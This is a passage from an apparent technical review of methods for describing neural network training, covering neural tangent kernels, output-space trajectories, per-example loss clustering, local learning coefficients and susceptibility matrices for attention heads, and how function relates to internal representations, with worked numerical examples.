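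The paper suggests that this could be used to identify grokking in advance. But the constraint on the weights operates from the first step, so the eigenvalues may reflect the constraint itself. A better test would use unconstrained networks that differ in when they grok. The estimated eigenvalues also depend on the chosen quantities and the number of modes, and they don't show what the network is learning.

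Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, used a *hidden Markov model* to divide training into stages. They calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. From these, the model assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates how likely each state is to follow another. Across 40 runs of modular addition, the fastest runs went directly from state 1 to state 3, while slower ones passed through one or two others. The overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route, compared with 0.59 and 2.08 in the first moves on the slower routes.

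Hu and colleagues call a state a *detour* if some runs avoid it and time spent in it is associated with slower learning. All 40 runs of an image classifier followed the same sequence of states, but removing two components that stabilise training introduced detours. Stabilising the modular addition networks, for example by adding normalisation layers, greatly reduced the delay between memorising and generalising. These interventions show that detours depend on how the network is built and trained. Because they affected much more than weight size, we can't conclude from them that an intermediate drop in weight size causes fast learning.

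## How can training be described by the network's outputs alone?

Rescaling a ReLU neuron can change the direction of a trajectory mode without changing the network's outputs. We avoid this problem if we record only the outputs on a fixed set of inputs. For a network with one output and 1,000 test inputs, this gives a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, which moves during training. Networks that do the same task are points in the same space, whatever their architecture, so we can compare them without matching neurons or attention heads.

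### How gradient descent moves the outputs

Let f be the list of outputs on the training inputs and y the list of correct outputs, and let the loss be |f − y|²/2. The table J from the previous section records how strongly each output responds to each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(f − y), where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. If the steps are very small, the weights θ and the outputs f obey

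dθ/dt = −Jᵀ(f − y)

df/dt = J(dθ/dt) = −JJᵀ(f − y) = −K(f − y)

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the *neural tangent kernel*, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It has a row and a column for every input. If the entry for two inputs is positive, a step that raises the output on one of them also raises it on the other.

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales. While K stays fixed, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the others. Suppose there are two inputs, K has rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), the outputs start at zero, and the correct outputs are 3 and 1. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. The initial error is (−3, −1), which is −2 times the first eigenvector plus −1 times the second.

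| Training time t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of error along (1, 1) | 2.00 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Size of error along (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Output on input 1 | 0.00 | 1.91 | 2.29 | 2.63 | 2.86 |
| Output on input 2 | 0.00 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.37 | 1.14 |

The output on input 2 rises past its target and then comes back, while each error pattern decays at its own rate, so the patterns are better coordinates than the separate outputs. If we consider all possible inputs instead of a finite list, the eigenvectors become *eigenfunctions*, which assign a number to every input. They play the same role as the modes of a linear network. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) treats each eigenfunction as a separate feature of the data and finds that those with the largest eigenvalues, which the network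 fits first, tend to be robust to small changes designed to fool the network.

### When the kernel changes

The equation for df/dt holds at every moment, but the exponential decay requires K to stay constant, and K depends on the weights. In the two-weight network y = w₂w₁x with the single input x = 1, K is w₁² + w₂², which grows from 0.02 to 2 as both weights grow from 0.1 to 1. If we held K at 0.02, we would predict that the network learns half the slope at about t = 34, but it does so at t = 2.30.

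Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how a network's outputs approach those of the fixed-kernel equation as the network gets wider. But *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains that theorists often define *feature learning* as a change in K during training. A fixed kernel therefore leaves out what many researchers want to study. Freezing J at its initial value also failed badly in Honarvar's reconstruction of Pythia-70M.

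Language models add two further complications. With their usual cross-entropy loss, the error in the equation becomes the difference between predicted and correct probabilities, and the patterns no longer decay independently even if K is fixed. Adam also gives each parameter its own step size, which replaces JJᵀ with a different matrix.

One response is to recompute K at each checkpoint. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, did this for small networks trained on modular addition. K's leading eigenvectors lined up with the Fourier waves that the networks use to add, and this alignment changed fastest near the onset of grokking. In the pretrained language model Gemma-3-270M, the leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of principal components of the activations did. These comparisons used features that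 Lin could specify beforehand, so they don't show how to interpret an eigenvector that matches none of them. K is also very large, and would have about 6.4 million rows for 128 texts and Pythia's 50,304 logits.

### A statistical theory of the changing kernel

*A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* examines why a changing kernel would favour some functions over others. It describes training using the error e = f − y and a *learning operator* M, which is the kernel K defined over the whole data distribution instead of a list of inputs. For squared loss and gradient descent with tiny steps, the error follows de/dt = −Me exactly.

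In the two-weight network, these quantities are enough to predict the rest of training, because dM/dt = 4s(σ − s), where s is the current slope and σ is the correct one. In larger networks, the change in M depends on second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the change in those depends on third derivatives, and so on. Two such networks can therefore have the same e and M and still develop differently.

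The theory replaces these missing details with an average over weight settings. It counts the settings that produce each function, counting a setting more if training visits it more often. The *entropic curvature* B measures how quickly this count falls as the function moves in a given direction. If B is small in some direction, many weight settings can produce functions in that direction.

The randomness of training then favours some orientations of M over others. If the eigenvalues of M stay fixed, the favoured orientation is the one with the lowest value of

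(τ/2) log det(I + MB)

where τ is the strength of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The paper proves that this value is lowest when M and B have the same eigenvectors and the largest eigenvalues of M go with the smallest of B. For example, if M has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and B has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the determinant is (1 + 4·1)(1 + 1·3) = 20 for this pairing and (1 + 4·3)(1 + 1·1) = 26 for the other. So noise should push a network towards learning fastest in the directions that the most weight settings can produce.

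In ReLU networks, these directions tend to be smooth. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at bends, and a rougher function needs more or sharper bends. For evenly spread one-dimensional inputs, the paper's bound on how much the bends must change grows with the fourth power of a wave's frequency, so doubling the frequency multiplies the bound by 16. Under some conditions on how the bends vary across weight settings, smooth directions have small B, and the noise favours learning them quickly even while the kernel changes.

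This would explain the well-known bias towards simple functions without assuming a fixed kernel. But the main text reports no experiments, and the theory needs strong assumptions. The noise must be equally strong in every direction of function space, which happens if random errors in the labels outweigh the network's own errors but not with ordinary minibatches. The optimiser's settings must also stay constant, which excludes learning-rate schedules and Adam's running averages. Another term in the theory favours turning M towards the current error, and the paper doesn't establish which effect is stronger in practice. It proposes testing this by comparing noisy and noiseless training at the same loss, since the effect of B should vanish without noise. B would be hard to measure in a large network, so for now the theory is more useful as an explanation than as a source of coordinates.

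### Many networks on one path

Researchers can follow a network's outputs without computing K. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They used 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, optimiser, other training settings and random start. They saved each run at about 70 points, which gave 151,407 models. They described each model by the probabilities it assigned to the classes for every image, a total of 450,000 independent numbers.

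To compare two models, they used the *Bhattacharyya distance*

−(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c)qₙ(c))

where pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the models give to class c for image n, and N is the number of images. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1, their distance on that image is 0.11.

Two networks can follow the same path at different speeds and so be far apart at any given training step. Mao and colleagues therefore compared models at equal *progress*. They drew the shortest path from "ignorance", where every class is equally likely, to "truth", where the correct class has probability 1. A model's progress is how far along this path the point nearest to its predictions lies.

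They then looked for a few coordinates that preserve the distances between all the models. Three coordinates captured 76% of the structure in the distances, and 50 captured 98%. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimiser, while weight decay and data augmentation had little effect. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of similar design but moved along it faster. On test images, three coordinates captured only 63%, and networks with different architectures followed more distinct paths.

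Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because networks with standard random weights all start with nearly uniform predictions, and successful training brings those predictions close to the correct labels. But the networks also departed from the shortest path in similar ways, perhaps because they learned easy images first. Networks that had first learned random labels started far from the others' path but soon joined it.

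A follow-up makes the shared path look less surprising. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) found that linear classifiers follow a similar path, although they can't fit all the training images. In their linear model, each step with learning rate α multiplies the error by I − αK, where K depends only on the inputs. For real images, text and sound, K has a few very large eigenvalues and many small ones. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, and α = 0.5. Ten steps remove 99.9% of the error along the first eigenvector, and 87%, 52%, 22% and 10% along the others. Most of the movement is therefore in a few directions.

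The scale of the initial weights and the number of training steps also affect how many directions matter. A low-dimensional path in output space therefore partly reflects the task, and isn't good evidence that two networks have learned the same internal features.

### Output distances in language models

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model by a vector of the log-probabilities it gives to 10,000 texts. After subtracting the averages over texts and over models, the squared distance between two models' vectors estimates the models' *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

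For Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart typically differed by 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte early in training, after warm-up, and by 0.01 to 0.05 late in training. Fully trained 410-million-weight models with different random starts differed by about 0.1 bits per byte.

The researchers also compared how the outputs and the weights moved between steps 120,000 and 130,000. The squared distance from the starting checkpoint grew roughly in proportion to time for the weights, as in a random walk, but only as about the 0.2 power of time for the outputs. Over a period ten times as long, the squared distance grows tenfold for the weights and by a factor of about 1.6 for the outputs. So the weights kept drifting while the model's behaviour had nearly settled. Kishino and colleagues suggest this happens because many weight settings give the same function.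 The exponent for the outputs was higher in larger models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.33.

These figures depend on the chosen texts. Other random samples from the Pile gave very similar distances, but Kishino and colleagues did not test other kinds of text. Using one number per text also discards information, since a model can get better at predicting some tokens and worse at others without changing the total.

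The choice of metric also matters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses the expected KL divergence between models that differ only in their random start. Earlier studies instead correlated the models' *surprisals*, the negative logarithms of the probabilities they give to tokens. If one model always gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another always gives them 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 (the first set squared and rescaled), their surprisals correlate perfectly, even though the second model is more confident.

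Other measures fail in the opposite way, by making similar models look completely different. The Hellinger distance, which Mao and colleagues rejected for image classifiers, multiplies the overlaps between two models' predictions over all images. Even if the overlap is 0.999 on every image, the product over 50,000 images is almost zero, so nearly all pairs of models appear equally far apart.

### Which skills appear together?

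Output distances measure how much a model's behaviour changed but not what it learned. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used accuracy on 91 simple tasks as coordinates. Of these, 38 combined other tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" and then capitalising it. They recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. The order in which tasks passed this threshold was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models from four families. Models learned copying early, and translation and most combined tasks later. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task passed the threshold no earlier than its parts.

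The agreement dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best accuracy. A model whose best accuracy is 10% reaches half its best at 5%, which hardly counts as having the skill, so a fixed threshold is more sensible here. But Liu and colleagues also put all the tasks a model never learned in joint last place. Failing the same tasks therefore adds to the correlation between models, even if they learn the easier tasks in different orders.

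Choosing the tasks in advance also limits what such a study can find. The alternative is to record the loss on every example and group examples whose losses fall at the same time. This can reveal changes that are hard to see in the average loss. Suppose the examples form four equal groups, and the loss suddenly drops by 1 on the first group at step 100, the second at step 200, the third at step 300 and the fourth at step 400. The average falls by only 0.25 each time, and with hundreds of such groups it would look smooth.

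One curve per example can still mix several skills, which Kangaslahti and colleagues separate by direction, as described in the previous section. Their method, POLCA, estimates how much movement along a direction b changes the loss on example x between two checkpoints as

(b · gₓ)(b · Δθ) + ½λₓ(b · Δθ)²

where gₓ is the gradient on that example, Δθ is the movement of the weights, and λₓ is the curvature along b. If the slope b · gₓ is −3, the movement along b is 0.1 and the curvature is 10, the change is −0.3 + 0.05 = −0.25. Adding up these changes over training gives each example a separate curve for every direction. Computing the curvature for every example would take too long, so they estimate it by rescaling the curvature of the average loss.

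Their model for three-digit addition was a three-layer transformer with 9 million weights. They measured its loss on 5,000 output digits every 20 steps and used 50 directions. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar curves and discarded outliers. The table gives the largest share of carries in any cluster and the share of clusters with a *hidden breakthrough*. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the sharpest change came, on average, after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off.

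| Curves grouped | Largest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation, by weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, by direction | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The share of carries is the highest found in any cluster, so a method that produces more clusters has more chances of a high score. But a cluster along the second of POLCA's 50 directions was 90% carries, so the result doesn't depend on searching all 50.

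In a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions left after filtering had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun fell when the loss on similar phrases in lists rose, and vice versa. The ordinary loss curves showed no breakthroughs except very early in training.

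POLCA no longer describes training by outputs alone, because its directions are in weight space. It also needs frequent checkpoints, and most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 50 times as far apart as those in the addition experiment. Its curvature calculations take a lot of compute, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have tested it only on small models.

### When the outputs agree

If two networks use different mechanisms but give the same outputs on every chosen input, they occupy the same point in output space. Adding more inputs may separate them. In modular addition, for example, a network that has memorised the training pairs and a network that has learned to add both answer those pairs correctly, but only the second answers the test pairs correctly.

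A more detailed measure can also help, as the restricted and excluded losses did by using the logits to reveal progress that accuracy missed.

If two networks agree on every input, no measure of their outputs can distinguish them, but their kernels may still differ. The two-weight networks described earlier both have a slope of 0.01, but their kernels are 0.02 and about 1, which is why one learned much faster than the other.

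## Can a component be described by how it responds to changes in the data?

A kernel can distinguish two networks with the same outputs, but it describes the whole network, so it doesn't show which attention head accounts for the difference. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings make the same predictions, offers a way to study one component at a time. Researchers randomly change the component's weights, without letting the loss rise too much, and record which inputs become harder to predict.

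### The local learning coefficient

Suppose a checkpoint lies at a local minimum of the loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*.

If the loss is w² for a single weight, the values of w with loss at most ε run from −√ε to √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, λ = 1/4, and if the weight has no effect, λ = 0. The network y = w₂w₁x has two weights, but its loss depends only on their product. Near a solution with a positive slope, the low-loss settings form a thin strip along a curve, so λ is 1/2, not 1. Roughly, λ is half the number of directions in which the weights can't change without raising the loss.

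Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a large network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling:

λ̂ = nβ(⟨L(w)⟩ − L(w*))

Here w* is the checkpoint, L is the average loss, and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over weight settings drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The number nβ sets how strongly the draws are weighted towards low loss, and γ sets how strongly they are weighted towards the checkpoint. If the loss rises as μv²/2 in some direction and γ is small, the average of v² is 1/(nβμ). The average rise in loss is then 1/(2nβ), and the formula gives 1/2 for any μ. The draws usually come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step.

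### One head, one kind of text

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed this measurement in two ways. For the *weight-refined* coefficient, they vary one head's weights and hold all other weights fixed. For the *data-refined* coefficient, they use the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code. The two restrictions can be combined.

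They studied a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The heads' weight-refined coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. When a clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' types, which the researchers had identified independently using attention patterns and ablations. In the second layer, induction heads had low coefficients, while heads that memorised many *multigrams* (common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps) had high ones.

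The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero), had nearly equal coefficients at the end of training, but on code 1:6 had a clearly higher one. Ablation confirmed the difference, since 1:6 mattered more for repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues also used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. The coefficients of several first-layer heads on this text fell as training went on, although ablation suggested that these heads predicted multigrams throughout. Further ablations explained the drop by showing that head 0:7 was responsible for one set of multigrams at step 8,500, but by the end mainly affected closing brackets and passed information to a bracket-matching head in the second layer.

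The estimates assume that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. If the sampler finds settings with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, the estimate can be negative. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads' coefficients more than their values.

### From coefficients to susceptibilities

A data-refined coefficient gives one number for a whole collection of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a related measure that works for single tokens. For a component C, let φ_C(w) be the rise in the average loss when only C's weights move. Now suppose other data replace a small fraction h of the training distribution. If ΔL(w) is the loss on the other data minus the loss on the original data, the probability of drawing w changes in proportion to exp(−nβhΔL(w)). The average of φ_C therefore changes at the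 rate −nβ Cov(φ_C, ΔL), where Cov is the covariance over the draws. Dividing by nβ gives the *susceptibility*:

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ_C⟩/dh = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL)

The covariance uses draws from the original distribution, so estimating it doesn't require retraining the network on the altered data. If the other data consist only of the token y after the context x, the formula becomes

χ_xy = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

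where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. Up to scaling, this approximates how fast the component's refined coefficient changes as the token becomes more common.

Suppose a network has two heads, A and B, and half the tokens in its text are repeated and half are new. Each head has two equally likely settings, one that leaves it unchanged and one that disturbs it.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loss on repeated tokens when disturbed | 0.4 | −0.2 |
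| Change in loss on new tokens when disturbed | 0 | 0.6 |
| Change in average loss when disturbed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Susceptibility to repeated tokens | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Susceptibility to new tokens | 0.01 | −0.02 |

With two equally likely settings, the covariance is a quarter of the product of the two changes. For head A and repeated tokens, φ_A changes by 0.2 and ℓ − L changes by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so χ = −0.2 × 0.2/4 = −0.01. If nβ = 30 and repeated tokens replace a tenth of the data, the formula predicts that the average of φ_A will fall by 0.03, from 0.1 to 0.07. The exact answer is 0.071. The extra repeated tokens make the disturbed setting less probable, so head A has less room to vary. (The real estimator also uses draws in which all the weights move, which this example leaves out.)

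Baker and colleagues say that a component *expresses* a token if the susceptibility is negative and *suppresses* it if the susceptibility is positive. These labels are right for head B and repeated tokens, because disturbing B makes those tokens easier to predict. But head A has a positive susceptibility to new tokens even though disturbing A doesn't affect them. They look suppressed only because disturbing A raises the average loss. Similarly, if disturbing a head raised the loss equally on every token, its susceptibilities would all be zero, however much the network depended on that head.

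Baker and colleagues interpret the sign using −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy), which is zero for head A and new tokens. They then subtract each head's average over all tokens, which makes the value positive again, so it is safer to read the sign as a comparison with the average token.

### Internal parts on one axis, inputs on the other

The susceptibilities form a matrix with a row for each token in its context and a column for each component. They are mixed coordinates because each entry depends on both a component and an input, whereas per-example losses are indexed only by input and head scores only by component. SVD of the matrix pairs patterns over tokens with patterns over heads. In the example, one pair accounts for the whole matrix. Its token pattern contrasts repeated tokens with new ones, and its head pattern contrasts head A with head B.

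Baker and colleagues applied principal component analysis to this matrix for the 3-million-weight model, one layer at a time. The first component was nearly uniform across the heads and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly separated word starts and spaces from word endings and repeated sequences. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, respectively, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads in all four training runs.

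### The embryology of a small language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed this matrix through the training of the same model. They took 20,000 tokens in context from each of 13 collections of text, giving 260,000 rows and 16 columns. They plotted the rows with *UMAP*, a method designed to place points in two or three dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. Biologists use UMAP to plot gene activity in developing embryos.

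Hoogland and colleagues had already divided this model's training into five stages, LM1 to LM5, using turning points in the whole network's local learning coefficient. The embryology study looked at four checkpoints, each near the end of a stage.

| Checkpoint | Stage | What the model learns | What the projection shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | End of LM1 | Common pairs of tokens | A thin body with the kinds of token mixed together |
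| 9,000 | End of LM3 | Multigrams, then previous-token heads | Word starts and word endings shift towards opposite ends; a group of spacing tokens breaks away |
| 17,500 | End of LM4 | Induction heads | The body thickens and separates into bands; the spacing tokens rejoin it at one end |
| 49,900 | End of LM5 | Not determined | The spacing tokens form a fin joined to the body at both ends |

The researchers call the final shape a "rainbow serpent" because they coloured each point by its kind of token. Its length runs along the first principal component, from tokens that most heads express to tokens that most heads suppress. Its thickness runs along the second, which the induction circuit strongly influences. Among repeated sequences, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500, so the thickening isn't just an effect of the plot.

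The fin, which was a new finding, consists of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, that follow other spacing tokens. Tokens further out in the fin have more spacing tokens before them, with hundreds at the edge. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, perhaps spread over many heads, but they haven't identified a mechanism. The model could instead respond more strongly to longer runs of spaces without counting them.

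All four training runs produced a similar layout and a fin. In the first two runs, a group of spacing tokens broke away from the body early in training, but this didn't happen in the other two. Different heads became induction heads in different runs, such as 1:6 and 1:7 in the first and 1:0 in the second. Because the rows are inputs that every run can process, the researchers could compare the layouts without matching heads. But the comparison relies largely on how the plots and curves look, so it is stronger evidence for a similar broad order than for agreement in detail.

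### Larger models and altered training data

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the trained Pythia-14M, using 780,000 tokens in context. They linked each row of the matrix to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many internal links and few links to the rest. They found 510 clusters, including clusters of words such as "thus" and "therefore", of opening brackets in multiple-choice answers, and of opening brackets in mathematical functions. About half of the clusters matched a feature in sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. The clusters also persisted when the researchers measured susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This suggests that the clusters aren't peculiar to the small model, but doesn't show when they form during training.

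Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by applying SVD to the probabilities of each next token after each context. The resulting modes describe patterns in the text, such as a capital letter following a full stop. A token's row in the susceptibility matrix is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes, minus a constant. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so their rows are similar too. But the rows can also be similar if the model hasn't learned the pattern that distinguishes the tokens. If clusters split during training, the model may therefore have learned a new distinction.

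If susceptibilities predict how a component responds to a change in the data, we can also use them to choose a change that produces a desired response. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the predicted response as dμ = χ dh, where χ contains the susceptibilities, dh lists the change in each kind of data's weight, and dμ lists the components' responses. They invert this equation to find the smallest such change. Some responses are impossible. In the example with two heads, giving repeated tokens more weight reduces head A's room to vary but increases head B's, so no reweighting can reduce both.

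Wang and Murfet reweighted the training data of the 3-million-weight model using the second principal component. Giving more weight to the tokens at the induction end made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They also stunted the spacing fin. These experiments pass the demanding version of the intervention test, because Wang and Murfet changed training and observed the predicted effect. The induction result is less surprising than it may seem, though, because extra training on repeated sequences should help induction whatever method selects them.

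A second experiment, which depends more on the theory, trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. One checked that the brackets were properly nested, and the other that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. In the Bayesian theory, if two solutions have the same loss but one has a coefficient lower by 1, that solution becomes roughly n times as probable as the other after n examples. Wang and Murfet reweighted the examples to raise one solution's coefficient relative to the other's, which changed the share of networks that learned each rule. They acknowledge that ordinary training may not follow the Bayesian probabilities, so the result is evidence for a link between the two as well as for the method.

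### How much depends on the sampling?

Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the SGLD settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood. They used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, and the two-weight network shows how such a choice can matter. If the correct slope is 1, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have the same coefficient, 1/2. But if we treat the loss as quadratic near each solution, these settings give an estimate of 0.08 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. The estimate therefore fails the reparameterisation test, even though the coefficient itself passes. Susceptibilities have the same problem because they use the same kind of draws.

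*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* found a different problem in Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Keeping the draws close enough to the original weights preserved the predictions, but this restriction then determined the draws almost entirely, so they contained little information about the loss. The paper instead used small random changes to the weights that mostly preserved the predictions. It measured the average curvature of the loss for all 144 heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints, on a task of closing brackets correctly.

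Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating it. The correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, with changes in the median ablation effect over all components, so much of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. At the final checkpoint, estimated learning coefficients ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

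The paper tested learning coefficients and curvature, not susceptibilities, so its results don't directly contradict the embryology study. They suggest comparing each head's curve with the average over all heads before linking the curve to a particular role. Draws that move far from the checkpoint may still be informative. Estimates from them partly tracked when the model learned the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, while the local measures did not.

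Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation for two heads on two kinds of text and found almost no correlation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information. It could also mean that susceptibilities measure something that hardly affects the model's behaviour, but the induction results make this less likely.

### Are the heads and the plot good choices?

The columns of the matrix depend on which components the researcher selects. If one head does two jobs, its column mixes them. In an analysis of heads, a job done by MLPs has no column of its own. Wang and colleagues point out in the embryology study that the same calculation works for other sets of weights, and that structures such as the fin can involve many heads at once. The method can therefore handle jobs shared among whole heads, but separating two jobs within one head would require smaller components.

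Analysing smaller components also costs more, because each one needs its own draws. Baker and colleagues report spending about $2,000 to analyse 384 heads in one checkpoint of Pythia-410M, and $5,000 for the same number in one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. At that price, covering all 154 public checkpoints of the larger model would cost about $770,000, although they normally use far fewer checkpoints and expect they can leave out many heads.

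The UMAP plot can distort large distances and make uneven data look evenly spread, so Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and considered only features that appeared in every version. Even so, the fin isn't visible in the first three principal components, and each later component accounts for at most 0.33% of the variance.

The best evidence for the fin comes from the matrix itself, where the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens change with the number of spacing tokens before them. That pattern doesn't depend on UMAP, but its prominence probably depends on the model's vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, in which many spaces are separate tokens. Gordon and colleagues find their clusters in the original matrix and use UMAP only for illustration. This approach is also better for studying training, because a row and a column of the matrix refer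 to the same token and head at every checkpoint, while a position in the plot has no fixed meaning.

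## Do representation-based and function-based coordinates capture different structure?

Susceptibilities describe both a network's internals and its function, but most other coordinates describe only one of them. The choice matters only if one description can change while the other stays the same, and in principle either can. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers changes the hidden activations but not the outputs, and changing only the last layer's weights does the reverse. Whether this happens in practice depends on what other constraints training places on the network.

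### When does the function determine the internals?

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies all the ways a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible training error. Suppose a network has to copy two inputs to two outputs, so that W₂W₁ is the identity matrix. One solution sends the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Another sends them to (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and its second layer undoes the change. The two networks compute the same function, but somebody who saw only the hidden vectors might think the second network treats the inputs as similar.

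Braun and colleagues describe the network's internals using the dot products between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs, which don't change if we rotate the hidden layer. Without further constraints, these dot products can take almost any values. To illustrate this, they picked a solution whose hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. They then worked out what happens if certain quantities must also have a small sum of squared entries.

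| What the solution keeps small | What this protects against | Do the training data fix the dot products? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing in particular | No |
| The product W₂W₁ | Noise in the inputs | No |
| The hidden activations and W₂ | Noise in the weights | Yes |
| W₁ and W₂ | Noise in the inputs, and in the weights if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance | Yes |

In the copying example, the squared weights add up to 4 in the first network and 7.6 in the second. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours the first solution or a rotation of it. Small random errors in the weights also harm performance 1.9 times as much in the second network. Selecting for good performance on new data doesn't favour these solutions, because solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset can still have almost any hidden vectors.

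A nonlinear network's representations can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its activations on 1,024 images so that they formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In other experiments, they kept the function exactly the same while rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons that don't affect the output. All three changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, though duplication increased sensitivity the least.

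This freedom affects common ways of comparing checkpoints. When the researchers moved a linear network at random among solutions with identical outputs, a linear classifier trained on the original hidden vectors soon stopped working. If a classifier works at step 10,000 and fails at step 20,000, its failure is therefore not evidence that the network has lost the information. In further simulations, the accuracy of predicting one network's hidden activations from another's depended mainly on which row of the table the networks came from, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

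### How close do the outputs have to be?

If two language models give identical probabilities on every input, an invertible matrix turns one model's final hidden vectors into the other's, as long as the hidden vectors and the rows of the unembedding both span the whole space. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the probabilities differ by a small KL divergence, there may be no invertible matrix that does this even approximately.

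Researchers constructed pairs of models that favour the same answers but arrange their clusters of hidden vectors differently. Both models become more confident as the rows of the unembedding grow longer. When the row length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' output distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between their hidden vectors, a measure like the one in SVCCA, never exceeded 0.001.

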